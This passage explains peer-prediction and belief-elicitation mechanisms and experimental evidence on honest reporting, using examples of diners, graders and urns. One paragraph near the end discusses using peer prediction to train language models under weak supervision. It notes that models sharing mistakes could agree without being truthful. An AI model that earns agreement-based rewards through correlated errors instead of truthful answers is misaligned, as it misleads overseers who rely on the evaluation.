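Radanovic and Faltings extended it to more answers. They score each prediction with a proper scoring rule and pay an extra amount when two answers match, equal to 1 divided by the share of people the other agent predicted would give that answer. Suppose a diner who had a bad meal predicts that 40% would say "bad", and one who had a good meal predicts that 80% would say "good". A match on "bad" then pays 1/0.4 = 2.5, and a match on "good" pays 1/0.8 = 1.25. A diner who had a bad meal sees a 40% chance that the other says "bad", so he expects an extra 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 from telling the truth and 0.6 ×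 1.25 = 0.75 from lying.

This requires self-predicting beliefs, meaning that an agent thinks others are more likely to have observed something if he observed it himself than if he observed anything else. With three or more possible answers and no restriction on beliefs, no payment that scores the answer and the prediction separately can work. Radanovic and Faltings (2014), in *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, later proposed a mechanism that also uses both an answer and a prediction, but without extra assumptions about how people update their beliefs.

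An extra question can also reveal how much evidence someone has, as it did with the two laboratories, even if the principal has no observations of her own. Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009), in *Collective Revelation*, ask each agent for an estimate and for how he would revise it after some hypothetical evidence. Suppose a diner puts the chance of a good meal at 0.7 and says he would raise it to 0.85 if he heard of ten more good meals. His present belief is then equivalent to having counted seven good meals and three bad. If the editor knows that he started from three and one, she can work out that he has had four good meals there and two bad. She infers the other diners' meals from their answers in the same way, and scores him on what his answers imply about those meals. This gives her more information than the Bayesian truth serum would but, like the regulator's calculation, it assumes a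 known starting belief and independent evidence.

### Searching for the right payment

Radanovic and Faltings (2018), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, keep to one question and accept that some answers will be dishonest. They use a payment called the peer truth serum. The principal chooses a probability P(x) for each possible answer x, and pays an agent who answers x a constant times 1/P(x) if another agent gives the same answer, and nothing if their answers differ.

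In the restaurant example, let P be the probability the editor chooses for "good". A match on "good" then pays 1/P, and a match on "bad" pays 1/(1 − P). The table shows a diner's expected payment if the others are honest.

| P | After a good meal: "good" or "bad" | After a bad meal: "good" or "bad" | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.67 or 0.29 | 2.00 or 0.57 | Always "good" |
| 0.7 | 1.14 or 0.67 | 0.86 or 1.33 | The truth |
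| 0.9 | 0.89 or 2.00 | 0.67 or 4.00 | Always "bad" |

As P rises from 0 to 1, the diners all say "good" until 0.6, answer honestly between 0.6 and 0.8, and all say "bad" above 0.8. These boundaries are the two beliefs a diner can hold after his meal. Outside the honest range, lying reinforces itself. For example, if diners with bad meals start saying "good", that answer becomes more likely to match and therefore more profitable.

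In general, an agent who has observed x is honest if Pr(x|x)/P(x) is larger than Pr(y|x)/P(y) for every other answer y, where Pr(y|x) is the probability he gives to another agent having observed y. Radanovic and Faltings prove that, under their assumptions, some range of values for P always satisfies this condition, however many answers there are, but the editor doesn't know where that range is.

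She can find it by looking at how often diners disagree. Suppose three-quarters of the restaurant's meals really are good, and one diner in ten answers at random whatever she pays. Two diners then disagree about 40% of the time in the honest phase but only 9.5% of the time in the others, where only the random answers cause disagreement. (Random answers would also distort the payments slightly, so the mechanism estimates how common they are and subtracts a correction.)

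The search is an example of what computer scientists call a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. Here each machine is a possible value of P, and its prize is the share of pairs who disagree in a small group of diners. The algorithm, AdaPTS, tries every value on one group. For each later group t, it chooses the value with the highest total of

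average disagreement so far + √(2 ln(t − 1)/N),

where N is the number of groups on which it has already tried that value. The second term is large for values it has rarely tried, so a few unlucky results can't rule out a good value for ever.

Suppose the editor's list is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and only 0.7 makes the diners honest. By a rough calculation, AdaPTS would use a wrong value for about 600 of the first 10,000 groups, but only about 1,200 of the first million. The expected number of dishonest answers grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of agents. Their share therefore shrinks towards zero, and the average of all the answers approaches what it would be if everyone were honest.

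No minimal mechanism with such limited knowledge can make the number of dishonest answers grow more slowly than log n. Suppose one payment works for diners with one set of beliefs, and another works for diners with a different set. The principal has to use noisy answers to find out which group she is facing. A classic result about bandit problems shows that any good method must try the wrong option a number of times that grows at least as fast as log n. The Bayesian truth serum avoids these dishonest answers, but it needs n predictions that the principal may not otherwise want.

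To use AdaPTS, the editor must still know roughly how wide the honest range is, because a list such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would miss it. Disagreement can also mislead her. If half the diners always said "bad", disagreement would be highest when the other half always said "good". Radanovic and Faltings suggest that she instead find the highest and lowest shares of "good" under any P, then look for a P whose share is well away from both.

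Their guarantee also covers only one equilibrium, in which diners are honest whenever the payment allows it and otherwise avoid at least one answer. Other behaviour could defeat the search. If P is 0.5 and everyone else tosses a coin, a diner expects the same payment from either answer and has no reason not to toss one too. Diners would then disagree half the time, more often than if they were honest, so the algorithm would settle on the coin tosses. Radanovic and Faltings leave protection against collusion to future work.

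### What matching answers can reveal

Simple rewards for agreement are still common because they are easy to explain. In the ESP game, two players see the same picture and score points when they type the same word. The game has produced labels for more than 100 million images. But a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" if he doubts his partner knows the species.

*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) shows that such games can elicit common knowledge, which is what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. Whatever the principal asks, there is an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that follows from their common knowledge, and either would do worse by deviating. This is another kind of partial elicitation, in which each player reveals only the knowledge he shares with the other.

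Without assumptions about what the players know, no mechanism can guarantee more. Suppose Ann recognises the species and Bob knows nothing about birds. Bob's answers follow the same pattern whether the picture shows a woodcock or a snipe, so the payment Ann can expect from each answer is the same too. Any answer that is best for her in one case is also best in the other.

Players may not even reach the equilibrium based on common knowledge. The following example uses the same numbers as one by Waggoner and Chen. A picture shows a snipe with probability 0.4, a woodcock with its head hidden with probability 0.35, and a woodcock with its head visible with probability 0.25. Ann always recognises the species. Bob recognises a woodcock only if he can see its head, and otherwise thinks a snipe slightly more likely.

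If Bob is honest, he says "snipe" whenever the head is hidden. When Ann sees a woodcock, she thinks there is a 58% chance that Bob will say "snipe", so she says "snipe" too. Bob works this out and always says "snipe" as well. They agree on "snipe" every time, although the bird is usually a woodcock and both sometimes know for certain that it is.

This doesn't happen if the principal asks for a mean and reduces each player's payment by the squared distance between their answers. Suppose she asks for the probability of a woodcock, and Ann starts by considering an honest answer of 0 or 1. Bob's best reply is 0.47 or 1, Ann's best reply to that is 0.47 or 0.69, and Bob's next is 0.57 or 0.69. The answers approach 0.6, the probability given what they both know. Waggoner and Chen prove that such reasoning always converges this way for means, but not for medians or most likely values.

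### When the answers are coarser than the evidence

Most of this theory assumes that the possible answers match what agents observe. But when a teacher asks graders to mark an essay "high" or "low", their answers are much coarser than their impressions. In *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025), each grader's impression is the sum of the essay's quality and a personal error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

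Suppose the teacher pays for matching marks and tells the graders to say "high" if their impression is above 0.1. A grader whose impression is 0.11 thinks there is only a 48% chance that another grader's is above 0.1, so she says "low". As graders like her do this, the effective threshold rises, which gives those just above it the same reason to say "low", until everyone says "low" about every essay. A threshold below zero falls in the same way until everyone says "high". A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small disturbance sets off the same drift. If graders observed only "high" or "low", honesty would be an equilibrium at 0.1.

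*Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) lets people choose how precisely to answer. Asked about tomorrow's weather, an expert can give a precise signal and someone else can say only "likely rain". One part of the method pays a person according to how much his answer improves the prediction of another person's answer. The paper's mechanisms make honesty an equilibrium, and a misreport earns as much as the truth only if it implies the same probability of rain. But the principal must know how each group's information relates to the weather.

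### Asking many similar questions

Having each agent answer many similar questions changes the trade-off between knowing the agents' beliefs and asking them for more. Suppose diners review a list of restaurants about which they start with the same beliefs. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed paying an agent $1 if his answer matches another agent's answer to the same question, and taking away $1 if it matches that agent's answer to a different question.

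If a diner who had a bad meal says "bad", he has a 40% chance of matching another diner's answer about the same restaurant and a 25% chance of matching an answer about a different one, so he expects to gain 15 cents. If he says "good", the chances are 60% and 75%, so he expects to lose 15 cents. After a good meal, he expects to gain 5 cents by telling the truth and lose 5 cents by lying. The answers about other restaurants stand in for the starting belief, so the editor needn't know it or ask for it.

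*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) extends the idea by paying for mutual information, which measures how much one person's answers reveal about another's. For example, suppose two honest diners each say "good" about 75% of the restaurants, and both say it about the same 60%. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "good" about only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%. The gap of 3.75 percentage points is a sign of shared information. If one of them reversed a fifth of his answers at random, the gap would shrink to 2.25 points.

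Altering answers in this way cannot increase the information in them. With enough similar questions, honesty therefore gives each diner at least as high an expected payment as any other strategy, whatever the others do. Kong and Schoenebeck get this result without knowing the diners' beliefs or asking for predictions, but their proof assumes infinitely many questions.

In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, however, any finite starting threshold drifts to zero under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. The graders then mark half the essays "high" and half "low", whatever pass mark the teacher announced.

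### When everyone gives the same answer

An equilibrium is uninformative if the agents' answers don't depend on what they know. Waggoner and Chen show that essentially every mechanism without verification has one. If the agents ignore their information, the payments define an ordinary game, and any equilibrium of that game is also an equilibrium of the mechanism.

The principal can at least try to make such equilibria unattractive. Under the editor's scoring rule, diners who all say "good" receive 0.96 each, compared with an average of 0.82 if they are honest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, they would gain $1 and lose $1 every time, for a net payment of zero, while honesty earns them 7.5 cents on average. Kong and Schoenebeck note that the Bayesian truth serum also pays at least as much in total under honesty as in any other equilibrium. But if all the diners swap "good" and "bad", their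 answers contain just as much information as honest ones, and no truthful mechanism that lacks knowledge of their beliefs can always pay them less for swapping.

Another reply is that the payment rule can make an uninformative equilibrium unstable. In the grading example, if only a few graders depart from such an equilibrium, simple matching rewards lead them to return to it, whereas Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment leads everyone to abandon it and give informative marks.

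Neither reply deals with graders who agree on something other than quality. Frongillo and colleagues mention the known problem of graders who base their marks on an essay's first word. If such a rule marked half the essays "high", graders who all used it would agree every time and earn 50 cents per essay under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. Honest graders with a threshold of zero would do more work and earn only about 17 cents.

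The same concern applies to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models when reliable supervision is scarce, on the principle that truthful and informative answers are more useful for predicting other answers. It presents evidence that the method works and resists deception. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and a shared mistake can also help predict another model's answer.

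## Do people answer partial questions honestly when paid to?

A payment can make the honest answer the most profitable one, but people still have to notice this, or believe a researcher who tells them so, and then act on it. Economists have tested whether they do, mostly with students playing for small sums.

Many recent experiments use the binarized scoring rule. The researcher calculates the usual quadratic score but pays it as a chance of winning a fixed prize. Suppose the prize is $8 and the forecaster thinks rain has a 0.7 chance. If he says 0.7, he has a 91% chance of winning if it rains and a 51% chance if it stays dry, or 79% overall.

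The researcher no longer has to assume that he is risk neutral, because he ends up with either $8 or nothing whatever he reports. If W is his overall chance of winning and u(x) is his satisfaction with x dollars, he expects

W × u(8) + (1 − W) × u(0) = u(0) + W × [u(8) − u(0)].

This rises with W as long as he prefers $8 to nothing. A forecaster whose satisfaction grew with the square root of the money reported 0.65 when the farmer paid the score in cash. Under the binarized rule, reporting 0.65 instead of 0.7 would lower his chance of winning from 79% to 78.75%, so he does best to report 0.7. Cedric Smith proposed paying in chances of winning a prize in 1961, and Hossain and Okui popularized the method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013).

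The rule still assumes that he combines the 91% and the 51% into a single chance of 79% and cares only about that combined chance. Someone who can't do this calculation, or who dislikes facing a 51% chance on a dry day, may prefer a different report.

### Showing people the payments

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested the rule on University of Pittsburgh students, with about 60 in each group. In each of ten rounds, a computer selected a red or blue urn. It told the student the chance that it had selected the red one, such as 8 in 10, and then asked for that chance, so the researchers knew what the honest answer was.

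They told every student that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize. One group also saw their chance of winning with each urn as they moved a slider to choose a report. A second group saw the same numbers and had a calculator to work out the overall chance. A third group saw none of these numbers. The table shows how often students reported something other than the chance they had just read.

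| Group | All rounds | When the chance was 50% | When it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Numbers and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Only 15% of the students who saw the numbers but had no calculator were accurate in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who saw no numbers. When the first group misreported a chance other than 50%, they more often moved towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme. A fourth group learnt their chances of winning only from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

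The payments themselves suggest why. These are a student's chances of winning when the red urn has an 80% chance:

| Report | If the urn is red | If the urn is blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A student who says 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers their overall chance of winning by one percentage point and raises their chance in the worse case by fifteen. Some students wrote afterwards that they had reported close to 50% because it gave them a 75% chance with either urn. Students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who would misreport. When the researchers showed another group only the pairs of chances, without asking about beliefs, most people failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance.

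None of this contradicts the theorem, which shows only that honesty gives the highest overall chance of winning. The experiment tests whether people choose the option with the highest chance, as the theorem assumes they want to. The stakes were very low, since one extra percentage point of chance at an $8 prize is worth 8 cents. The students also had no secret to protect, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a consultant who sells forecasts for thousands of dollars, or the forecaster with the satellite picture, would do.

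The bias can still change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment on gender and competition, asking subjects for their chances of finishing first, second, third and fourth in a group of four. Among subjects who saw no numbers, men were more overconfident than women, and this helped explain why more men chose to compete, as in the original study. Among subjects who saw the numbers, both findings disappeared.

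Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias towards 50%. However, they reanalysed the original data, so their report can't show whether other subjects would behave the same way.

### Listening to people decide

New experiments by Paul Healy and John Kagel cast doubt on how general the bias is. They put students in pairs who had to submit the same answer and could discuss it in a chat window (Healy 2026, *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture slides). Students who misreported on purpose would presumably mention it to their partners.

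Of the 307 students, 122 faced the binarized rule and 63 saw no payment details. The other 122 faced a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method that used a list with 100 rows. Each row offered a choice between $8 if the event happened and $8 with a stated chance, which rose from 1% to 100% down the list. A student's report determined where she switched from the first option to the second, and the computer drew one row to pay. A false report gives her the option she likes less in some rows, so she does best to be honest even if she can't combine chances as the binarized rule requires.

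Two people independently read the chats. Under the binarized rule, 11 of about 60 pairs had experimented with the on-screen calculator, but only two had discussed submitting something other than what they believed. With the list, one pair had experimented with the calculator and one had discussed misreporting. No pair did either when they weren't given payment details.

The students also answered alone, and most got the simple questions right:

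| Question | List | Binarized rule | No details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of drawing one of 12 red marbles from 20 | 91.7% | 96.6% | 92.1% |
| Chance of an event with probability 50% | 91.5% | 84.8% | 93.7% |
| Median of a simple distribution | 69.2% | 83.9% | 74.2% |

Students had the most trouble with the median, and some seemed from their chats not to know what a median was. One pair settled on 55 after one of them had correctly said 60. Paying for an honest median doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the question. Seeing the payment details may help with harder questions, since Healy reports that students without them did as well as the others on easy questions but worst on hard ones.

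He concludes that these results don't replicate the Pittsburgh findings. Differences in design might explain this. The Pittsburgh students moved a slider while his typed a number, and the two experiments illustrated the question and presented the calculator differently. A follow-up with about 500 American adults online also differed from the original in several ways. The work is unpublished and partly preliminary.

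In one of the preliminary tests, Healy and Kagel paid some students according to the absolute difference between their report and the outcome. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not expects to earn the most by calling it certain. Only one of more than 30 students mentioned this in the chat, and that student's partner dismissed it. Students answering alone gave slightly more extreme reports than before, but pairs did not. If people stay honest when lying pays, the payments may have little to do with their honesty under a proper rule. They may dislike lying, or not study the rule.

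### Three predictions or four probabilities

A researcher can ask about the spread of a belief in several ways without asking for every detail of it. For *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, a University of Mainz discussion paper, Eyting and Schmidt (2019) asked 282 people in Frankfurt about five uncertain quantities, including the total of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and the temperature on a past day.

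In half of the treatments, participants reported the probabilities of four fixed ranges. In the others, they made three predictions: one with guesses that were too high penalized three times as heavily as guesses that were too low, one with equal penalties, and one with guesses that were too low penalized three times as heavily. The best predictions under these penalties are the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so participants can report quantiles without knowing what a quantile is. Both methods paid in chances of winning €10.

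Each method reveals three points of the cumulative distribution. With ranges, the researcher chooses the amounts and learns the probability of staying below each one, while with predictions she chooses the probabilities and learns the amounts. Because the experiment compares two partial questions of similar size, it doesn't show whether people are more honest when asked for less.

On the first question, people who gave probabilities took 96 seconds on average, and people who made predictions were 25% faster. By the last question, the gap had shrunk to 11% and could have been due to chance. Those who made predictions also reported feeling less insecure and more content.

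Eyting and Schmidt tested for overconfidence by looking at where outcomes fell within the stated distributions, which are too narrow if outcomes land in the tails too often. They found consistent evidence of overconfidence in eight of fifteen comparisons for people who gave probabilities, and in none for people who made predictions. One possible reason is that people round small probabilities down to zero. But three points don't determine a whole distribution, so the measured spread also depends on the curve the researchers fit through them.

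The predictions were biased for the dots and the temperature, but the probabilities were not. The ranges probably helped the people who reported probabilities. The screen held between 150 and 250 dots, and the ranges divided the possible numbers into four equal parts, with boundaries at about 175, 200 and 225. A person with no idea how many dots there were could infer from these boundaries that 200 was a reasonable guess, while someone making predictions got no such hint.

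The researchers then gave everyone more information, either weak or strong, and asked again. The dice players, for example, saw either two or six of the ten dice. Strong information removed the bias for temperature. Except for the dots, the predictions were now at least as accurate as the probabilities. Fixed ranges are less useful when people know different things, because someone who has seen six high dice may put nearly all the probability in one range.

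Finally, the researchers asked each person whether they would pay a stated number of credits to receive as many credits as the uncertain quantity turned out to be. For example, someone who expected 35 credits from the dice should agree to pay 33 but not 37. About 50% to 85% of decisions fitted people's stated beliefs, depending on the question. The decisions of people who had made predictions were 3% to 15% more likely to fit after strong information, but there was no difference after weak information.

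Asking about many ranges weakens the incentives. De Haan's random-partition method is meant to prevent this, but de Haan supports it with proofs and simulations, not experiments with people. Participants would have to trust or understand an extra random draw, and the Pittsburgh results show that a rule with good theoretical properties can still mislead people.

### Insurance between a choice and a belief

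Experiments on games often pay subjects both for what they do and for predicting what the other player will do. A subject who dislikes risk can then use one payment to insure against a low payment from the other, which economists call hedging.

For example, suppose a subject earns $10 from cooperating if her partner also cooperates, and nothing if he doesn't. She thinks he will cooperate with probability 0.6. The researcher also asks her for this probability and pays her up to $10 for her answer, using the quadratic score.

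| Reported probability | Total if he cooperates | Total if he does not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $18.40 | $6.40 | $13.60 |
| 0.5 | $17.50 | $7.50 | $13.50 |

By saying 0.5, she gives up 10 cents on average but gains $1.10 in the worse case. She is still tempted to say 0.5 if her score sets her chance of winning a prize, because an extra prize is worth more to her when her choice has earned nothing. The researcher can remove the temptation by picking one of the two tasks at random and paying only for that one.

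Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues tested in 2010 whether subjects take opportunities to hedge. According to Pęski and Stewart, subjects did so in some problems, changing their choice, their stated belief or both. Healy lists the same study as finding no hedging problem in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a game in which one player decides whether to cooperate after seeing what the other has done. Whether people hedge therefore seems to depend on the game. Healy also cites a 2013 experiment by Armantier and Treich that found very little hedging.

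In 2009, Rutström and Wilcox compared paid and unpaid belief questions in a repeated game and found that paying for beliefs affected how people played. Pęski and Stewart suggest that the payments may have made subjects think differently about the game, rather than giving them a reason to distort their choices. If so, paying for beliefs can change the behaviour that the researcher wants to study even when the payment leaves the game's incentives unchanged and gives subjects no reason to hedge.

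Results from other experiments on this effect are mixed. Healy lists three in which belief questions made no difference to play. In games where people could contribute to a common fund, the questions lowered contributions in one study and raised them in another. Schotter and Trevino (2014) nevertheless judge, in their survey of this literature, that asking for beliefs is not too intrusive.

Researchers can also check stated beliefs by seeing whether people act on them. In one study of games with three choices for each player, subjects made the best choice for their stated belief 69.4% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. But in 14 such games, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that the beliefs that would explain their subjects' choices didn't match the ones the subjects had stated. Such a mismatch doesn't prove that people lied, because they may have reported their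 beliefs honestly and then failed to work out the best response.

### When payment helps

Paying people for their beliefs may help even if they are mostly honest anyway. Healy, who wrote a handbook chapter on belief elicitation with Greg Leo, reviews the evidence in another lecture from the same course. Several of the studies Healy lists found that paid answers were less noisy and closer to the truth. Without payment, people more often gave convenient answers such as 50% or 100%.

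The benefit of payment depends on the person and the problem. In a 2022 experiment by Burfurd and Wilkening, payment reduced errors among people with a basic grasp of how to update a probability. Among people without it, payment made no difference when the new evidence was informative, and made answers worse when the evidence was uninformative and they should have kept their original estimate. Payment may have led them to look for an unnecessary calculation.

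Trautmann and van de Kuilen asked people for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't. The two answers more often added up to one when the researchers didn't pay for them. In an online study, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method with simply asking people what they thought. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of that study, reports that the complex methods' theoretical advantages don't always produce better data.

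These comparisons mix two effects, because payment can make people report their beliefs more honestly and also work harder to form them. A farmer who buys a forecast wants both effects, but a researcher who wants to know what people already believed may not want the extra effort, since it would change the belief she is trying to measure.

There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. In a 2025 study that Healy cites, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher asked firms to predict their own revenue and paid them if the guess was within 10% of the actual figure. Higher payments reduced overconfidence. But a prize for coming close, like the stationmasters' first bonus, doesn't elicit the mean. If a firm gives revenue of $10 million a 70% chance and $30 million a 30% chance, its mean is $16 million, but a guess of $16 million would never win. The firm does best to guess close to $10 million. A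 researcher who took that guess for the firm's mean would think the firm was too pessimistic, when it had only given the answer most likely to be paid.
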